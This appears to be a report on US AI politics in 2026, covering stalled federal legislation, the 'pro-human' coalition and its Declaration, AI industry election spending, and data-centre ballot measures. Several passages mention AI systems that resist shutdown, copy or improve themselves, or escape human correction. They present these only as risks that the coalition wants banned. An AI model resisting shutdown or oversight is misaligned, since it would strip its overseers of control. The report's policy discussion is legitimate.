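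The Republican leaders were not persuaded. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act before its pre-election recess. Trump gave Republican voters an unusually clear party cue by calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and comparing it to his own impeachments.

The Senate talks stalled too. Cruz said he was "frustrated" that he and Klobuchar did not yet agree on a bill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

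### What the new Congress may do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. AI safety quickly became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate, where Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men on November 19 that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he asked for a plan on the first day and named the party's priorities as "affordability, accountability, and AI safety". He wanted support for independent testing of AI and rules to hold companies accountable, and he suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI without people directing the work.

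Van Hollen's answer was to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He would start by advancing bills that already have support in both parties. He also proposed a bipartisan House-Senate committee. Hickenlooper preferred a special Senate committee. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had already proposed a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

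Schumer led the Senate's last big effort on AI, in 2023, and sought support from both parties. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that he made a serious mistake by doing much of the work in private, because this made the process less accountable. Private meetings might help senators compromise before they have taken public positions, though the 2023 meetings did not produce a comprehensive law.

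In his letter, Hickenlooper hoped a new committee would keep attention on AI while "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" on the subject. These goals may be hard to combine. This open bid for issue ownership may well be good electoral strategy, but any federal safety law in the next two years will need Republican votes, and Republicans have less reason to supply them if Democrats get the credit. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change suggests a further risk, that Republican voters may come to doubt the danger because the warnings come from Democrats.

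The number of Republican senators a bill needs depends on whether Trump vetoes it. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, ending debate would take four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 11 if everyone voted, plus two-thirds of the House. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto and welcomed this, expecting the threat of one to produce lighter regulation.

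Congress could also pass nothing. Trump wants it to override state laws, so preemption is the obvious thing for Democrats to offer him in exchange for federal safety rules. But they need a deal less than he does. If Congress fails to act, the California and New York laws remain law unless a court strikes them down, and a company that publishes a safety plan for California has in effect published it for the whole country. Democrats who dislike the terms can wait, as they did when they rejected the draft in June.

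## The "pro-human" coalition on AI

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, people from unions, churches and both political camps were forming an alliance against companies that want AI to replace people. They call themselves "pro-human". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, brought them together. In 2023 FLI had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who later started his own AI company.

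In October 2025 FLI published a shorter statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In the 2023 letter, FLI had mainly asked laboratories to stop voluntarily, whereas a prohibition would require governments to act. The new signers were also more politically diverse. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible. Among the political figures were the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon, who was a strategist in Trump's first White House, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser.

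### A meeting without the industry

In January 2026 about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a fuller set of principles. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded FLI, had invited them. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives.

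FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen companies' size and money let their views dominate other events. In 2017, Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had endorsed 23 principles for AI that FLI drew up at a conference in Asilomar, California, but all three now run companies competing to build the systems that FLI warns about.

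The guests agreed quickly. Even the least popular principle had 94% support. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, compared the subject to poison in the water supply, which most people oppose whatever their politics. The 94% figure is less impressive because FLI chose whom to invite, and people who saw no problem with AI had little reason to come. Still, the guests disagreed about nearly everything else and could easily have failed to produce a document.

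### What the Declaration demands

FLI released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. It contains 33 principles under five themes, and many of them would bind companies.

| Theme | Examples of what it would require |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it; an off-switch for powerful AI; no systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown |
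| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies, bailouts or exemptions from oversight |
| Protecting the human experience | Tests of chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts; labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work; no exploiting children's emotional attachment |
| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete one's personal data, even from the data used to train AI |
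| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children; independent safety standards |

Legislators could turn some of these demands, such as the labels and the liability rules, into a bill fairly directly. The most far-reaching demand is much less definite, because nobody has settled who would decide that scientists agree about superintelligence or how to measure "strong public buy-in".

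The Declaration's website lists 908 individual signers and 313 organizations. The unions include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the announcement, also lists the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all signed again. FLI had kept the AI industry out of New Orleans, but the website now lists one prominent signer from it, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

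Signing the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Pro-Human AI Declaration* commits signers to little, since its introduction says they agree with "the spirit" of the principles. FLI also first named the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, as a signer, and had to correct this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

### Five reasons for one document

The AI researchers mainly fear loss of control. The people supervising a system may be unable to correct it or switch it off if it becomes more capable than they are. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety fears, has campaigned with the coalition for this reason.

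Unions are more concerned about jobs. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added its own statement to the Declaration, calling work "an essential element of human dignity" and asking for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a voice for workers in how companies develop AI. It also urged people not to treat AI adoption as inevitable, because the technology cannot replace the knowledge and experience that many jobs require. That claim conflicts with the warnings of the researchers, who expect AI to outdo people at nearly everything. Both groups can support an off-switch, but they would probably disagree about which laws are urgent. Some critics of the industry go further and regard talk of AI doom as another form of hype, an objection noted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

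Parents joined because chatbots had already harmed children. Megan Garcia's son died by suicide after interacting with one, and she wants Congress to protect children from AI and social media. The Declaration's rules on testing, addiction and emotional attachment respond to cases like hers.

Religious and family groups share that concern, but they also believe that humans have a special status that no machine can acquire. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. The Declaration's preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The ban on legal personhood for AI matters most to these groups, although nobody in the coalition seems to object to it.

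The power of a few rich companies angers both the left and the populist right, who describe it in almost the same words. Bernie Sanders complains that a handful of the world's richest people have made nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon says Americans will not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore".

One person can hold all of these views. Sanders wrote in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that AI kills "jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". The coalition's members disagree more over remedies.

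| Demand | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|
| Human control, an off-switch, child protection, labels, company liability, no AI personhood | All signers, at least in spirit |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | All signers, at least in spirit |
| Collective bargaining and a role for workers in developing AI | AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
| No new data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | Sanders and the New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |
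| A treaty with China to pause advanced AI | Sanders |
| Cutting China off from American AI technology | Bannon |

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, 2026, FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Several hundred people came (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). The advertised speakers included Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had led the vote against the ten-year moratorium; Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*).

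Bernie Sanders spoke first. He called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", rather than a progressive or conservative issue. Bannon followed and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He acknowledged that they had quite different opinions of President Trump.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to do it, and he and Casar planned to introduce a bill the following week to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". He said "this is going to have to be executive action", meaning an order from Trump.

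An order would be quicker, but Trump would have to be willing to give one. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) noted that he had rejected new federal guardrails the day before the event. Sanders's plan also depended on Trump, because it required him to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their summit the next week. In the speech where he proposed this, Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon was better placed to influence Trump, but there is no sign that he had changed Trump's mind.

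Sanders and Bannon were just as far apart on China. Sanders's treaty would have both countries pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Both policies respond to the most common objection to a pause, that the United States would lose the race to China, which House Speaker Mike Johnson had repeated that weekend. Sanders would end the race by agreement, while Bannon would try to make sure China could not win it. A president could use a chip embargo as leverage for a treaty, but Bannon did not present it that way.

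Sanders and Bannon differed less in their reactions to the companies. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in an essay to rein in development of the most advanced systems, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it. Sanders welcomed the companies' pledges as a start, but said that a driver racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just slow down a little. Bannon suspected that the executives wanted the public to bear the risk, including through bailouts, while they kept the profits.

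Some members also had party politics in mind. Garcia hoped that both Democrats and Republicans would treat AI as a central issue in the midterm elections. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, hoped that Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and she thought it would help them win. Her goal is understandable for a union leader whose members' allies are mostly Democrats, but a Democratic campaign on AI safety would give Republican voters the kind of party cue that the coalition was designed to avoid.

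### The progressive groups' own plan

In July 2025, eight months before the Declaration, more than 90 progressive organizations launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the plan Trump was about to announce. The announcement by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, lists unions, civil rights groups, consumer advocates and environmental campaigns, including Color Of Change, the National Organization for Women and Friends of the Earth. It lists no recognizably conservative organization.

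The groups shared the Declaration's hostility to big technology companies and its concern for children. But they also objected to the use of AI in policing and immigration enforcement, and to the air pollution, water use and energy demand of data centres. The Declaration has no principle on any of these subjects or on racial discrimination. In the state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied, the parties divided most reliably over race, so leaving it out probably made the Declaration much easier for conservatives to sign.

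The progressive plan came before the Declaration, so its members were not rejecting the Declaration. The American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen supported both. But the plan does show how much of the left's AI agenda an alliance with Bannon leaves out. Even without conservatives involved, the progressive groups did not agree on detailed policies and left those to each organization.

### Objections and replies

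Prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House object to the coalition's goals, dismissing FLI's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. Others question whether there is really a coalition. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, described the two men's proposals as "far apart", and Curi found that speakers at the September event agreed on the need for safeguards but not on which ones. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* had already warned that a broad alliance of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble.

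The organizers know their members disagree. Javorsky said she kept hearing in New Orleans that people would not have "the luxury" of debating their other issues if they got AI wrong. Weingarten described the Declaration as a starting point for pressuring politicians. She argued that a legislator can ignore a teachers' union asking for child safety rules, but would find it harder to ignore several unions, religious organizations and some of their usual opponents asking together.

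This is a good answer while the coalition is only demanding that somebody act. It will be less useful once Congress offers a specific deal, because the coalition's members may then have different second choices, as the opponents of cloning did in 2002. The White House's framework of March 2026, which spared state laws on children but not those on AI development, is one example of what such a deal could look like. A family group might reasonably accept it, but the researchers would lose the state laws they care about most. Garcia has indicated that she would refuse, saying parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill about social media.

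The coalition's dependence on a single organization, FLI, is another weakness. FLI published the 2025 statement, chose the guests for New Orleans and hosted the September event. It is also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. If FLI changed its priorities or ran short of money, it isn't clear that anyone else would keep these groups together.

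Allen replied that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that a statement can only inspire one. Javorsky cited public support for the principles in a poll reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), but FLI conducted the poll itself, so it does little to answer a complaint about FLI's influence. Weingarten gave a better reply, saying that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The union's place in the 2025 progressive plan supports her. The coalition's members already had concerns about AI when FLI persuaded them to sign a joint statement.

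### Few results so far

No law or recorded vote in Congress can clearly be credited to the coalition. The Senate voted against the moratorium in July 2025, before the coalition existed, although some of the same groups campaigned for that result. Blackburn and the Republican governors had their own reasons for opposing the moratorium.

Sanders and Casar's bill most closely matches the coalition's main demand. It had little chance of passing in 2026 because the House was about to leave for its pre-election recess and Johnson opposed any moratorium on AI development. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, endorsed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event. There is little basis for attributing her decision to the coalition, since researchers' warnings and the companies' own calls for a slowdown had already been in the news for days.

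Individual members have achieved smaller results without needing the wider alliance. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Weingarten's union reached an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data from being used to train AI. The Florida partnership does show, though, that a Republican governor was willing to work openly with FLI.

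It is early to judge a coalition whose founding document is nine months old. FLI's tax status prevents it from endorsing candidates, so it cannot directly reward politicians who adopt its principles or punish those who don't.

### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies began to argue among themselves about human control. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason as many people do about self-driving cars, that once the machine is demonstrably safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he also said that in many cases people would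 want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic.

Amodei answered on November 25 that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He opposed letting AI govern, saying it must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He then accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Amodei and his rivals all had commercial reasons to care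 how this looked, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

The slogans Amodei complained about are close to the coalition's own. The Declaration's first principle is that humanity must remain in control and that people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Wang, Altman and Amodei could probably all agree to that, since it lets people choose to delegate. The Declaration's stricter demands, above all the ban on superintelligence, would separate them from the coalition. Amodei came closest to one of those demands when he wrote that the use of AI to build more powerful AI may need limits.

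Suleyman seems to have been the only signer of the Declaration to join the argument publicly in its first days, and he took Amodei's side against the slogans (Constantin 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). As an executive at a competing company, he hardly speaks for the unions and churches. Sanders, Bannon and FLI do not appear to have made much of the quarrel, although it gave them an easy target. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, did take up the theme that week. He cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". This was the kind of religious argument that conservatives had brought to the coalition.

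The quarrel could still cause trouble inside the alliance. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, called support for a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but Williams (2026) made a similar claim in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, citing another writer's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. That is a rough guess, and "handover" can mean anything from automated medicine to rule by machines. Even so, religious conservatives who joined the alliance to stop a transhumanist project may begin to ask how many of its safety researchers object only to replacing human rule too soon, rather than to replacing it at all.

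## Party factions, industry money and the 2026 US midterm elections

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon could share a stage in September 2026 because each of their parties is split between people who want to hold AI companies back and people who want them to build faster. The AI industry and its critics spent tens of millions of dollars before that November's midterm elections to support their allies in both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. On election night, nearly every town that voted on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, chose to keep them out or restrict them.

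### Six factions

In May 2026, the political scientist Kyle Saunders mapped these divisions in *AIPolitics 18*, placing politicians, donors and activists in four groups, one for AI and one against it in each party. The table below splits two of his groups, separating social conservatives from populists and moderate Democrats from those who mainly want growth.

| Party | Faction | Prominent members | What they want |
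|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Technology investors | Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel, David Sacks | Fast development and few rules |
| Republican | Populists | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley, Tucker Carlson | Less power for large technology companies |
| Republican | Social conservatives | Marsha Blackburn, the Institute for Family Studies | Protection for children and families |
| Democratic | Progressives | Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, large unions | Limits on corporate power and protection for jobs |
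| Democratic | Moderates | Gavin Newsom, Jared Polis | Negotiated rules that the industry can live with |
| Democratic | Growth advocates | Reid Hoffman, Ritchie Torres, the Chamber of Progress | A party that is friendlier to technology |

The Republican investors are few, but they have direct access to the White House, where Sacks advises Trump on AI. Saunders thinks this access, along with shared donors and a popular podcast, has let them act together despite their differences. He expects the arrangement to be fragile, because it works only while the donors agree with one another and with the officials they support.

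The Democratic growth advocates have no such access, so they are trying to persuade their own party. Dave Vorland, a former Biden defence official, wrote a 65-page paper for the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left tech trade group. He argued that the Biden administration's hostility to the industry had cost Democrats working-class voters and young men. Saunders considers the pattern real but warns that the paper serves its funders. Progressives, who outnumber this faction, disagree among themselves. Some want to break up monopolies, while Sanders and the unions worry more about job losses.

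A weakness of Saunders's map is that it doesn't separate support for AI from opposition to regulating it. He counted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as a pro-AI Democrat, but the industry's biggest political network spent millions that spring to keep Bores out of Congress because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Saunders classed Elon Musk as a Republican who wanted to speed up AI, but by September Musk was endorsing a slowdown.

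### The White House case against slowing down

Dario Amodei had called for that slowdown, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis also supported it. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour. Trump rejected the idea on September 13.

Trump's main argument was that the United States should not give up its lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins," as he told reporters. He added that winning would itself help with the technology's risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also thought the warnings were exaggerated, and blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but didn't say what kind. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*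 (2026) reported that his allies also said the companies' warnings might be self-serving.

The argument about China is the strongest of these if the main danger is a hostile government with better AI, but it is much weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control the most advanced systems, because the country that won the race would face that problem first. Trump's case therefore depends mostly on his claim that this loss of control won't happen, and he gave no evidence for it. The suspicion about motives is reasonable, since large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals. But a slowdown would delay their own products too, and their warnings could be correct even if they serve the companies' interests.

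Sacks and other supporters of the administration also accused Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had helped set off the alarm, of coordinating with nonprofits that Republicans see as hostile to the industry. Coxon denied it. For Republicans who knew little about AI, the accusation was itself a cue about where their party stood.

### Three accounts of the dividing line

Saunders explains the factions with a longer history of the parties. In 1960, Democrats and Republicans were divided mostly by economics. Race, religion and culture gradually changed who belonged to which party, and by 2024 education was the best single predictor of party support, with graduates leaning Democratic and people without degrees leaning Republican. In his account, views on AI do not follow this newer divide. Warren and Hawley both attack the power of technology companies, though they favor different remedies.

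Saunders says his map describes the political class rather than voters, most of whom rank AI well below the cost of living. Political scientists disagree about how much voters follow leaders, and the answer affects how the public will divide over AI. If voters mainly follow leaders, as in the standard account of how race came to divide the parties after 1964, then AI will split the public however the leaders choose. Saunders has long argued that voters' existing views play a larger role, because people move to the party that suits those views once leaders make their differences clear. In that case, existing attitudes to technology and regulation should shape the split, whoever is running AI policy.

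In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier discuss the "pro-human" coalition, which frames the issue as humans against machines. They think this framing has philosophical merit but limited political appeal. They prefer to contrast populists with institutionalists, who defend established institutions and democratic norms. They argue that Trump had made the Republicans the populist party, but that his December 2025 order against state AI laws served wealthy companies at consumers' expense. In their view, this gave candidates of either party an opening to campaign against AI's harms.

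This explains well why Bannon's followers might feel betrayed. It explains Democrats less well, because Bernie Sanders is as much a populist as Bannon, and the article does not make clear what an institutionalist would want from AI policy.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the technology right loses influence as public attention to AI rises. The reasoning applies to lobbying in general. A small group with money and access can quietly settle an issue while few voters care about it. Once many do, a politician who sides with the donors risks losing votes that the donors' money may not make up for.

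Leicht's claim fits Congress and the elections better than it fits the White House. In 2025, Republican senators dropped the moratorium on state AI laws once people noticed it. But Trump did not soften his position in September 2026, when attention was highest and several industry leaders were asking him to. He will not be on the ballot again, so voters have less influence over him than over members of Congress.

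### Two networks and a primary in Manhattan

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists the network's main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

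The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, though Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Both networks want to protect children online, and they disagree most about state laws.

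Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, to avoid tying its cause to one party. Their advertisements often had little to do with AI. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won his primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI explicitly. Voters could not learn from it where Republicans stood on AI.

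The networks fought each other over Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Three other AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Bores came a close second in June.

Neither side gained much from the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Leading the Future had defeated Bores, another supporter of regulation had won. Public First had spent heavily and lost. Bores said the race had shown that AI, once thought a minor issue, was now "at the forefront". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that his opponents had wanted to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. He thought it was too early to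 call either strategy a complete success or failure.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican with a similar message, did better the same week, winning a Utah state Senate race. The White House had opposed his state bill on frontier models. Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that he had attacked AI super PACs and technology oligarchs during the campaign.

### AI money and cryptocurrency money

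News reports after the election often combined cryptocurrency and AI money into a single total of $250 million and said it had mostly backed losers. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency industry's share at $170 million, and White's spending tracker shows $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The crypto industry spent $64 million, more than a third of its total, against the Democrat Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race, which he won. Data centres were an issue in that race, but the industry opposed Brown over crypto.

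The AI networks mostly stayed out of close general elections. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They did poorly in several of the closer contests.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's network | Lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
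| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost to Troy Jackson (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First's network | Lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First's network | Lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
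| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost to Don Davis (D) |

The figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), except the higher figure for South Carolina, which comes from Stan. Guardrails Alliance favours stronger regulation. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran an advertisement in Kansas promoting AI and warning that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

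In these races the candidate's party mattered more than the donors' views on AI. Republicans lost whichever side funded them, and the supporters of regulation succeeded where they had opposed a Republican. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and the issue may have helped her. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so the Republican defeats are weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates for their AI funding.

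The industry disagrees about how well its political spending worked. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First, which speaks for the other camp, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

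Win rates are a poor measure of either industry's influence. A super PAC that backs a candidate who would have won anyway doesn't change the election, but it may gain a grateful member of Congress. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards. Whether the $10 million was wasted depends on how the members it helped vote on AI bills.

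### Data centres on the ballot

On November 3, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counted 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres that passed and 13 measures favouring them that failed. Of the measures that passed, five were complete bans and twelve were partial bans. Nine of the 41 were only advisory. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

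About half of the measures were in Ohio. The bipartisan group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Several got more than 70% of the vote, including those in Sunbury, Pataskala and Urbana (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

Nobody has published a breakdown of these votes by party, but the majorities were so large that they must have included voters from both. In a town with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican voters, a 70% majority requires the support of at least 40% of each party. Urbana is in a strongly Republican county, so many Republicans must have supported the restriction there.

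The measures are less informative about the country as a whole, because towns where people dislike data centres are the most likely to vote on them. They are also weak evidence of opinion on AI safety. Residents worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and someone can object to a data centre for those reasons while using a chatbot every day. In Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's terms, opponents had made AI an issue of local land use and energy policy, where party loyalties are fairly weak. A campaigner who wants rules on loss of control of AI cannot assume that the same majority would support them.

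### Did AI scepticism become Democratic?

Among candidates, data centres did begin to look like a Democratic issue. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, reported that the newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had promised moratoriums on new data centres and taken tougher positions than their Republican opponents. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. In Ohio, Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (quoted in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Georgia Democrats campaigned on electricity bills and won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996.

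These victories are weaker evidence because Democrats also did well elsewhere. The party gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and two days after the election Republicans had not added seats in any chamber. Ruddock, who welcomed the results, acknowledged that one issue rarely decides a statewide race and that voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. Vorland had expected hostility to technology companies to keep hurting Democrats. The election makes that harder to argue, but it doesn't prove that the hostility helped.

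Democratic politicians may still believe that it helped, and they will decide what the party says next. Candidates had started to divide by party over data centres, while voters in places like Urbana had not. Fiorina's work on abortion suggests that sorting begins this way, with the political class dividing before voters do. The sorting could also go no further, because Republicans who have just lost seats have a good reason to adopt a popular position. They could do so easily on data centres, since even the White House wants to leave siting decisions to the states.

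AI safety is less clearly associated with one party. Lasher and Bores ran on it as Democrats, Fiefia ran on it as a Republican, and Public First supported candidates from both parties. The clearest party cues so far conflict, with Trump dismissing the danger and Senate Democrats planning to make AI safety a priority.

### How Anthropic came to look partisan

Anthropic's dispute with the government shows how a company can become associated with a political party without seeking to. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

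Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

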